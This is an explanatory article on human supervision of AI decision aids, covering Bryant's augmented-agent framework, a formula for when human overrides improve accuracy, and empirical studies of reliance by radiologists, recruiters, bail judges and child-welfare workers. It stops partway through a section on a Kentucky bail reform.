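# Human bias and overdependence in the supervision of augmented agents

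## What is an augmented agent, and who supervises it?

Doctors in many hospitals read scans with diagnostic software. The software marks any region that resembles disease, often with a score for how strong the resemblance is, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient and which test to order next. When the two disagree, the software may have marked an old scar as a tumour, or the doctor may have missed a small tumour. So the hospital needs to decide who corrects whom. It can let the doctor dismiss any mark without giving a reason, send disagreements to a second doctor, or have the software block a discharge until somebody has dealt with the mark.

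In *Augmented Humanity*, a work of theory about how digital technology affects human action, Peter Bryant (2021) calls a pair like this an augmented agent. It consists of a person or an organisation and an artificial agent that work together so closely that they act as one. Two of Bryant's warnings apply to the hospital's problem. People's biases and short-sightedness can distort the whole system when people do most of the correcting, and people can become docile and dependent when technology does most of it. The obvious remedy for either danger may worsen the other. A hospital that hands decisions to the software to contain its doctors' biases could end up with doctors who no longer question the software, and returning those decisions to the doctors could bring the biases back.

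### Agents and supervision

Bryant distinguishes three kinds of agent by what directs their actions. Biological and social processes direct a human agent, with technology playing at most a supporting part. Digital processes direct an artificial agent, with people playing at most a supporting part. An augmented agent combines human and digital processes "to significant degrees", and its results are a joint achievement. Bryant does not say how much is significant, but a pilot flying with modern avionics (one of his examples) clearly qualifies, and a writer with a pen clearly does not.

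Diagnostic software is harder to classify because some of it only produces a score. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency in AI as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and they contrast it with passive AI systems. By that standard, a program that scores an image is close to passive, while one that books the follow-up scan itself is clearly an agent. Bryant seems to care more about how closely the doctor and the software work together than about how much the software can do alone. If the score regularly shapes the doctor's diagnosis, the two work together closely enough to treat as one agent for most purposes.

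He defines supervision as observing and monitoring a process and then directing it. In practice, this means setting, checking and correcting what the joint system does, which software can do as well as people. The doctor supervises the software when she dismisses a mark on a scan, and the software supervises her when it stops a prescription that would clash with another drug. Supervision is human-dominated when directing and correcting the system depend mostly on people's judgment, and technology-dominated when they depend mostly on automated rules, monitors or models.

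Bryant argues that human supervision alone is not enough, because unaided people can only supervise activities up to a certain complexity. That complexity includes both the human part of the activity (composing a letter, say) and the technological part (the pen). Writing with a pen or riding in a carriage goes only slightly beyond the limit. Writing a news article on a computer goes further beyond it, and so does riding in an autonomous vehicle, where the passenger does little and the technology does a great deal. The further an activity exceeds the limit, the more its supervision has to include technology. If supervision falls short, part of the activity runs without adequate control. Bryant's examples are a vehicle that acts against its passenger's wishes and a perfectly written article that is racially biased.

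### Why the pairing is difficult

Bryant expects trouble because the human and artificial partners process information differently. People are comparatively slow and attend to what is near, while artificial agents are increasingly fast, wide-ranging and precise, and react to fluctuations too small for people to notice. Bryant acknowledges that this is a broad generalisation. The comparison doesn't entirely favour artificial agents, since he describes them as focused and human thinking as holistic. For example, a diagnostic system may draw on more scans than a doctor could see in a lifetime but have no access to what the patient said about a fall last month.

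People build such systems because the differences can be useful, as each partner can make up for what the other lacks. But Bryant sees three ways the combination can go wrong if nobody coordinates the partners well. The artificial agent may dominate, so that the joint system behaves as the machine would have alone. The human may dominate, in which case the technology carries human bias and short-sightedness further and faster than a person could. Or neither may dominate and the two may diverge, which leaves a system that is fast and slow, or oversensitive and insensitive, at the same time.

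Divergence is the least intuitive of these, and Bryant gives a mechanism for it. The artificial agent updates several times in the time a person takes to update once. Suppose a monitoring system on a ward revises its estimate of a patient's risk every few minutes, while the doctor revises hers at the morning and evening rounds. If she can absorb the interim changes at each round, the two assessments differ slightly between rounds and then agree again. If there are too many changes to absorb, the remaining mismatch carries into the next cycle and grows. In Bryant's diagram of this second case, half of the system's components are out of step partway through the first cycle, and all of them are by the end of the next. The diagram illustrates a possibility and contains no data. He treats supervision as a continuing job because a doctor and a monitoring system that agree in the morning may disagree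 by evening.

### Nine patterns of supervision

To lay out the options, Bryant crosses three levels of human supervision with three levels of technological supervision and numbers the nine resulting segments.

| | Low human supervision | Medium human supervision | High human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High technological supervision** | 7 (technology-dominated) | 8 | 9 (both strong) |
| **Medium technological supervision** | 4 | 5 (both moderate) | 6 |
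| **Low technological supervision** | 1 (both light) | 2 | 3 (human-dominated) |

In Segment 1, there is little supervision of either kind, and people follow inherited routines with simple tools. Bryant associates this segment with premodern life but expects it to survive in places such as religious and cultural communities whose members prefer it. It preserves ways of life people find meaningful, but it can also entrench any biases and narrow views already in the routines.

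In segment 3, the human-dominated case, ordinary human values and commitments guide the system. This is appealing, but it also exposes the system to human short-sightedness and bias. A doctor's judgment, for example, reflects her blind spots as well as her concern for her patient.

Segment 7, the technology-dominated case, makes the fullest use of what digital systems can do. Bryant fears that it will shut out human contributions it needs, and that people will become "digitally docile and overly dependent". Docility need not be a fault. The economist Herbert Simon used the word for people's readiness to learn from one another, and Bryant too regards it as natural to sociable beings. But Bryant worries that people will extend it to artificial systems so freely that control passes to the systems, perhaps while the people still feel in charge. Digital docility in this sense is a settled habit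 of letting digital systems decide, without the will or ability to question them.

Segment 5 has moderate supervision of both kinds. This leaves considerable freedom, and he thinks it may suit exploratory and creative work. The risk is incoherence, because neither partner may exercise enough control to hold the work together. Segment 9 has strong supervision from both sides and fits complex, fast-changing settings. His example is expert medicine, where the doctor and the artificial agent each supervise critical parts of the work. The main risk is conflict inside the augmented agent, when two assertive supervisors steer the work in different directions and nobody has coordinated them.

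Bryant thinks each segment's pattern can be effective in some context, and he does not rank them. The mistake, in his view, is a poor match between pattern and context, such as choosing human-dominated supervision where the balanced arrangement of segment 5 would have worked better. An activity can also move between segments. He places surgery with pre-digital technology in segment 5 and digitalised expert medicine in segment 9, and he expects augmented agents to switch between patterns, possibly in real time. So the doctor and the diagnostic system might work under one pattern for a routine chest X-ray and another for an emergency.

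### Limits of the framework

Bryant describes the book as "largely conceptual and prospective" and says its proposals need further elaboration and testing. The grid is therefore a way to sort arrangements, but it isn't evidence that any of them produces bias or docility.

Even for sorting, the grid has problems. Bryant cautions that his diagram shows the relative significance of human and technological supervision, not their absolute strength. If only the ratio mattered, segments 1, 5 and 9 would be the same pattern, because the two kinds of supervision are evenly matched in all three. But he gives them quite different merits and risks, so the amount of supervision must matter as well as the balance, and he supplies no measure of either. Two observers could put the same radiology department in different segments if one went by the rulebook, which gives the doctor full authority over every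 diagnosis, and the other went by what happens on a busy night, when the doctor approves nearly everything the software proposes. The grid provides no way to decide which of them is right, although a hospital would most want to know how formal authority differs from actual influence.

The claim that every pattern suits some context has a similar weakness. Without an independent test of which patterns suit which contexts, anyone can explain a failure afterwards as a poor match and a success as a good one, so no result could count against the theory. The two warnings about dominance are easier to test, because researchers can observe whether people who control a system distort it with their biases, and whether people who defer to a system lose the habit of questioning it or the ability to do so.

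Other frameworks classify human-machine collaboration differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model would therefore describe the doctor and the diagnostic system by a profile, with analysis highly automated and the choice of treatment hardly at all, whereas Bryant's grid would place them in a single cell. Parasuraman and colleagues also offer criteria for choosing a level, which Bryant does not. The main criterion is the effect on human performance, followed by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of the outcomes. However, a scale from manual to automatic implies that more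 automation means less human involvement, so it has no obvious place for segment 9, where both partners check the same work closely. Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, consider technologies that can develop the protocols of an organisational routine or select the actions within it. They distinguish four forms of "conjoined agency", with assisting, arresting, augmenting and automating technologies, and theorise about how each form affects the way a routine changes and responds to feedback. "Augmenting" is just one of their four forms, whereas Bryant's augmented agent covers close collaboration in general.

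A grid with one axis for people and one for technology also leaves out the employer. Fisher and Fleming (2025), in *Competing with smart machines*, studied passenger train drivers and their managers in the United Kingdom. The drivers needed great stamina to work with algorithms and semi-automated trains, and managers added to the strain by threatening that driverless trains were imminent. Drivers responded by trying to perform like robots, and often failed. This qualitative study covers one occupation in one country, so it doesn't show how common such pressure is. But it suggests that the balance between a person and a machine depends partly on what an employer has told the person about their future.

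### Override, reliance and automation bias

The evidence on both of Bryant's warnings comes largely from research on how people use automated advice. In this research, an override is a human decision that departs from what the machine recommended or did, regardless of who was right. For example, a doctor overrides the software if it marks a shadow as a tumour and she records it as a scar.

Over-reliance means accepting machine output that the person should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting output they should have accepted. The other two possible results are correctly accepting output and correctly rejecting it.

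| | Doctor accepts the output | Doctor overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

A count of overrides is not very informative by itself. A doctor who overrides the software in ten cases out of a hundred may have corrected ten errors or introduced ten. To distinguish the two, measures of reliance have to compare each decision with the correct answer.

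The word "should" in these definitions could refer to how a decision turned out or to what the person knew when making it. Suppose that the software is nearly always right and that nothing in a particular scan gives the doctor reason to doubt it. If she accepts its output and it turns out to be wrong, her decision may still have been sensible given what she knew. Scoring reliance by outcome is convenient for experimenters who know the right answers, but a hospital deciding whether to retrain the doctor would also want to know what evidence she had.

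Automation bias is a tendency to favour automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can cause over-reliance in a particular case, as can tiredness or a lack of the knowledge needed to spot the mistake. The bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output despite contrary information. For example, the software marks a harmless nodule as suspicious, and the doctor orders a biopsy although an earlier scan shows that the nodule hasn't changed in years. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice or act on something because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the software leaves a fracture unmarked, and the doctor, who would probably have found it without the software, moves on to the next patient. Omissions are easy to miss in a hospital's records because the doctor and the software agree, so there is no override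 to review.

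## When does a human supervisor improve on the machine alone?

A doctor who supervises diagnostic software will correct some of its errors and overturn some of its right answers. The hospital gains only if her corrections do more good than her mistakes do harm, and a short calculation shows how good her judgment has to be.

### A formula for joint accuracy

Suppose that the software answers one yes-or-no question about each scan, such as whether it shows a fracture, and that it is right with probability *p*. The doctor sees the answer and either accepts or overrides it. She accepts a share *a* of the software's right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, so *b* is her rate of over-reliance and 1 − *a* her rate of under-reliance. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. The pair is therefore right whenever she accepts a right answer or overrides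 a wrong one, and its joint accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Without her, accuracy is just *p*. She raises it only if the errors she corrects, (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), outnumber the right answers she overturns, *p*(1 − *a*). Rearranged, the condition is

(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is how many times as likely she is to override a wrong answer as a right one, and the right side is the odds that the software is right. If the software is right 90% of the time, those odds are nine to one, so to improve on it she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition by counting cases. The condition also applies to a judge who departs from a risk score or a manager who departs from a hiring test.

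Bryant's two warnings correspond to different terms. A supervisor who rejects good output out of bias or overconfidence has a low *a*, and a docile supervisor has a high *b*. The table compares three doctors.

| | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Joint accuracy at *p* = 0.90 | Joint accuracy at *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident doctor | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.870 | 0.897 |
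| Selective doctor | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.933 | 0.966 |
| Docile doctor | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

On a thousand scans, software that is 90% accurate gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The overconfident doctor and the selective doctor each catch 60 of the wrong ones. But the overconfident doctor also overturns 90 right answers, so the hospital ends up with 30 fewer right answers than it would get from the software alone. The selective doctor overturns only 27, so it ends up with 33 more. The docile doctor doesn't change the software's accuracy, so the hospital pays her salary without getting any more right answers.

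So docility looks safer than overconfidence here, but that depends on the software staying accurate. Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and the software's accuracy drops to 70% without anyone noticing. If the doctors' habits stay the same, joint accuracy drops to 70% with the docile doctor, but only to about 81% with the overconfident doctor and 86% with the selective one.

If the software improves instead, even the selective doctor, with the same habits, starts to lower accuracy once the software passes about 95%. At 99% accuracy, the software gets 100 of 10,000 scans wrong. She still corrects 60 of those errors, but she also overturns 297 of the 9,900 right answers, so joint accuracy falls to about 96.6%. Her judgment is no worse than before, but there are more right answers for her to overturn and far fewer errors for her to correct.

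Someone who can't tell the software's right answers from its wrong ones overrides both at the same rate, so *a* equals *b*. If the software is right more than half the time, she does best to accept everything. Some real supervisors come close to this. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which the machine was right about 67% of the time. In one condition, participants corrected the machine in 4.1% of all cases and wrongly overrode it in 10.0%. They therefore accepted about 85% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones.

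### Unequal costs and other complications

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as overriding a right one. At *p* = 0.99, the selective doctor is then worth having if 60*k* exceeds 297, or when *k* is greater than about 5.

In medicine, both kinds of mistake can end in a missed fracture. A doctor sends an injured patient home if she accepts a wrong "no fracture" or overrides a correct "fracture". So although a missed fracture is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, that alone doesn't show that medicine meets this standard, or justify weighing the software's errors more heavily than hers. A weight of five makes more sense if most of her wrong overrides only lead to further tests, as they would if she mainly overrode the software to take a closer look.

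The formula also assumes just two possible answers. When there are many possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects a wrong one may replace it with another wrong one. At *p* = 0.90, the selective doctor would have to find the right replacement at least 45% of the time to break even. The formula fits language models even less well, because their output can be partially correct or subjective (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*), in which case there may be no single right answer to score against.

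A single value of *p* can also hide errors that cluster in one group of patients. Suppose the software is right for 72% of a minority who make up a tenth of patients, and for 92% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, and the overconfident doctor still lowers it to 87%. But she raises accuracy for the minority from 72% to about 82%, and lowers it for everyone else from 92% to about 88%. If a hospital removed her because of the overall figure, the patients whom the software serves worst would lose the benefit of her corrections.

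Rare disasters are harder to handle because they have little effect on an average, and the hospital's records may contain no examples for estimating how often a doctor would catch one.

### Measuring reliance from both sides

A hospital can't work out *a* or *b* from the figures it is most likely to have. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the machine's answer. Like a raw count of overrides, neither accounts for who was right.

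At *p* = 0.90, the selective doctor overrides 87 answers in every thousand. If a colleague overrode 87 at random, about 78 of those overrides would be wrong, and joint accuracy would be 83% rather than 93%. The possible range is wider with a weaker machine. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the machine is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its answers, final accuracy could be anything from 40% to 100%.

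A raw override rate can still rule out some claims of success. If a person overrides more than twice as many answers as the machine gets wrong, most of the overrides must be mistakes, even if they include every machine error. That limit is an override rate of 20% for software that is 90% accurate and 2% for software that is 99% accurate.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that even knowing how often people accept right and wrong advice isn't enough. A doctor who accepts a right answer may have judged the advice well, or she may have reached the same answer by herself. To separate the two, they ask people to answer first, then show them the machine's answer and let them revise. They count only the cases in which the person and the machine initially disagreed, and they calculate two rates:

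- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the machine's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the machine was wrong.

A person who accepts all of the machine's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a person who ignores all of it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores well on both.

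The selective doctor's results could arise as follows. Suppose that, unaided, she would correctly read 810 of the 900 scans that the software gets right and 75 of the 100 that it gets wrong. If she switches to the software's answer in 70% of the 90 cases where only the software is right, she ends up accepting 873 of its right answers. If she keeps her own answer in 80% of the 75 cases where only she is right, she corrects 60 of its errors. These results give the values in the table, *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.40. Even if she always kept her own answer when only she was right, she would correct just 75 errors. On the other 25, she would have made the same mistake as the software, so she could correct them only by abandoning an answer that the software had just confirmed.

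Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice about 30% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted wrong advice about 72% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rate of switching to correct advice rose to about 39%, while the rate of resisting wrong advice hardly changed. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and machine together outperform each alone, and neither the group with highlights nor the group without them met that standard. They acknowledge that answering before seeing the advice may have anchored participants to their own view. In practice, a doctor may see the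 software's mark before she has formed an opinion.

Participants resisted bad advice less often in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That puts *b* at about 0.6. If the software is 90% accurate, a supervisor with this *b* would have to accept about 96% of its right answers to be as accurate as the software alone.

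It's unclear how well such numbers carry over to professionals. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, 20 of which used novices. Researchers were also still divided among three views of what appropriate reliance means.

### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper converted the results to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples.

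On average, the combination of human and AI did slightly worse than whichever partner was better alone. The effect size was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is small by convention. But the AI usually helped people, and the combination outperformed people alone with an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the relevant comparison is with people alone, which favours using the software.

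These averages cover very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used an AI with 73% accuracy on each of several tasks. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. In classifying bird photographs, people scored 81% on their own and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone.

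Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can do as well as the better of the two by ignoring its advice, but someone who is worse has to defer to it repeatedly, often against their own judgment.

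The type of task also mattered. The combination did worse by 0.27 where people chose among fixed options and better by 0.19 where they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. The joint-accuracy formula describes only this second arrangement.

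The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the overall average is a poor guide to how well people work with today's much stronger models. The split by relative skill may hold up better. If it does, more human-AI pairs will perform worse than the AI alone as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

### How radiologists weigh machine evidence

A supervisor who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on its results if she has information it lacks and combines it well with the machine's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals do this by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's disease probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the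 X-ray. Many of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the pooled judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own reports would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

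The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who would otherwise have been confident that the disease was absent. Extra information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

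To find out how, the researchers fitted a model in which a radiologist's final belief depends on two weighted terms:

log(final odds) = *w* × log(strength of the machine's evidence) + *v* × log(own odds).

An ideal reasoner gives both terms a weight of 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

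Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at three to one because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would triple the odds. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she reaches nine to one, or 90%. But if the prediction is based only on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and she should stay at three to one, or 75%. If she treats it as independent but gives it half the weight it seems to deserve, she reaches about five to one, or 84%. In this example, neglecting the AI partly makes up for counting the shadow twice.

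Double counting is the riskier of the two errors. Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who only underweights the AI is still better off with it, since she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Double counting can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the prediction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point with a model in which people who ignore the overlap between their knowledge and the AI's can gain or lose from using it, depending on how large that overlap is and how capable the AI is.

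Neither of Bryant's warnings fully describes the radiology results, because the same radiologists relied too little on the AI in one respect and too readily took its agreement as confirmation in another. The findings generalise only to a limited extent, since the AI was an image classifier from 2019 and the standard of accuracy was expert opinion, although the results held up under several other ways of constructing that standard.

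### What changes with stronger machines

A later experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), found a different reason for underweighting. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of probability estimates from the language model GPT-4o. When the model was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer. The paper attributes nearly all of this shortfall to overconfidence. Participants gave the model's estimates about the right weight but put too much faith in their own judgment. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because showing a doctor how accurate the software is might cure unwarranted doubt about it without making her less sure of herself.

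The researchers then estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They already knew how often participants were right at each level of AI confidence, so they applied those rates to the new model's estimates without recruiting more people. In the best arrangement, people still decided some cases, though far fewer than before, and accuracy was only negligibly higher than with full automation. The participants were laypeople, however, and a doctor who has examined the patient may contribute more.

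People who are skilled at a task may not be good at supervising an AI that does it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Riedl and Weidmann, who found that a person's ability with AI is a distinct trait from their ability alone. A hospital that chose supervisors purely on their unaided diagnoses might therefore not get the best ones.

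Peh and colleagues design work tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant, and they need to know what the candidate contributes. The "AI floor" is their term for the success rate of a candidate who simply submits the AI's output. In the joint-accuracy formula, this is the docile doctor's score, *p*. A high floor makes a test question much less informative about the candidate. By their formula, if the floor is 90% and a candidate succeeds 95% of the time, the question gives only about a twentieth of the information it would give without the floor. They also advise measuring the floor again whenever the model changes.

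A hospital that judged its doctors on ordinary cases would have the same difficulty. If the software is right 99% of the time, a doctor will have, on average, one error to catch in every hundred scans.

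## How do people's biases distort a system they mainly supervise?

Many courts, employers and welfare agencies use a predictive tool but let a person make the final decision. A judge can jail a defendant whom the tool rates as low-risk, and a recruiter can hire the applicant with the worst test score. This is human-dominated supervision. Researchers can use its records to check whether overrides meet the break-even condition outside the laboratory.

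Bias can distort the results in four ways. A supervisor may override the wrong cases. Supervisors may differ so much that the outcome depends on who is on duty. Someone who sees the machine make a mistake may stop trusting it, even if it is still more accurate than they are. And people may pass their biases to the machine through the examples it learns from, its default recommendations and the corrections they make.

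### Overriding the wrong cases

Overrides are hard to evaluate when the decision prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, got around this by comparing recruiters with one another. They studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. The firms worried most about turnover, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without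 it, so the ratings were useful.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were about 6% shorter. This suggests that recruiters did not usually have good reasons for their exceptions, such as an impressive interview, because exceptions made for good reasons should have led to better hires.

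The firms' data showed hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants who got the job after green ones turned it down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month but the firm hired later. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, green applicants stayed about 14% longer and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Exceptions showed no sign of making up for their short stays by working faster, although only about a quarter of hires had productivity data. The study doesn't show how much of the damage came from prejudice and how much from honest misjudgment.

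Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison between human and machine. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only that risk, but they could disagree with the tool's assessment of it. They overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases overall and in 54% of those where it recommended detention.

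Some judges are simply more lenient than others, which isn't the same as being worse at predicting misconduct. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share, lowest scores first).

A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does gets a Δ of zero, however lenient she is. A positive Δ means her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

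The second term is hard to estimate because the tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed. The researchers used the court's rota, which matches judges to the cases on a shift more or less at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. That endpoint estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that score were released. Repeating this for different scores gives the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

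On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and about 69% did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, though the second estimate has a standard error of 14 points. If every defendant had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those the judges chose to release. The total number committing misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per hundred defendants, because more people would have been free.

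When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. This check matters because the judges may have had aims that the unweighted measure misses, such as preventing the most serious crimes. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates and left out new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of behaviour because they depend partly on where the police patrol.

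### What the better supervisors do differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise), so luck doesn't explain the differences between them. The better judges overrode the tool at least as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Frequent overrides were a warning sign in hiring, but here a cap on overrides would have restricted the best judges as much as the worst.

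The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the data available to the tool. The better judges were more accurate than the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges were less accurate than the model of theirs, which suggests that they were mostly adding noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

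In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants who posed the same risk. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, while years of experience and political affiliation made no clear difference.

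The strongest field evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For more than a year, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had noticed the errors.

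Workers largely recognized when a displayed score was too low. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at resisting false alarms. When the screen showed investigation as the default, they investigated 66% of families overall and 57% of those for whom it should not have been the default.

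The recalculated score is available for every family, investigated or not, which avoids much of the problem of hidden outcomes. But it is still only a prediction. The study shows that workers could partly make up for a broken tool, which is easier than improving on one that works.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could see the original records, had time to inspect them and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. By contrast, the bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Neither workload nor access to information can be the whole explanation, though, because the better and weaker judges worked in the same court and received the same kind of report.

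Feedback may matter too. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their exceptions. Judges may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but they never find out which of the people they jailed would have behaved well, so they learn caution more than accuracy. None of these studies varied feedback or workload experimentally, so it's unclear how much changing either would improve overrides.

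### When the outcome depends on who is on duty

Even if no single supervisor is prejudiced, differences between supervisors can distort the results. In the mid-Atlantic court, some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so whether a person waited for trial at home or in jail could depend on which judge was on duty.

Such differences can also create a racial gap. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a reform in Kentucky, where judges could already see a risk rating for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk. She compared how judges' decisions changed for these defendants and for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Bail decisions are on record for everyone, so she didn't have to estimate hidden outcomes, but her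 results don't show which overrides were mistakes.

The recommendation increased the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Before the reform, judges had treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores similarly.

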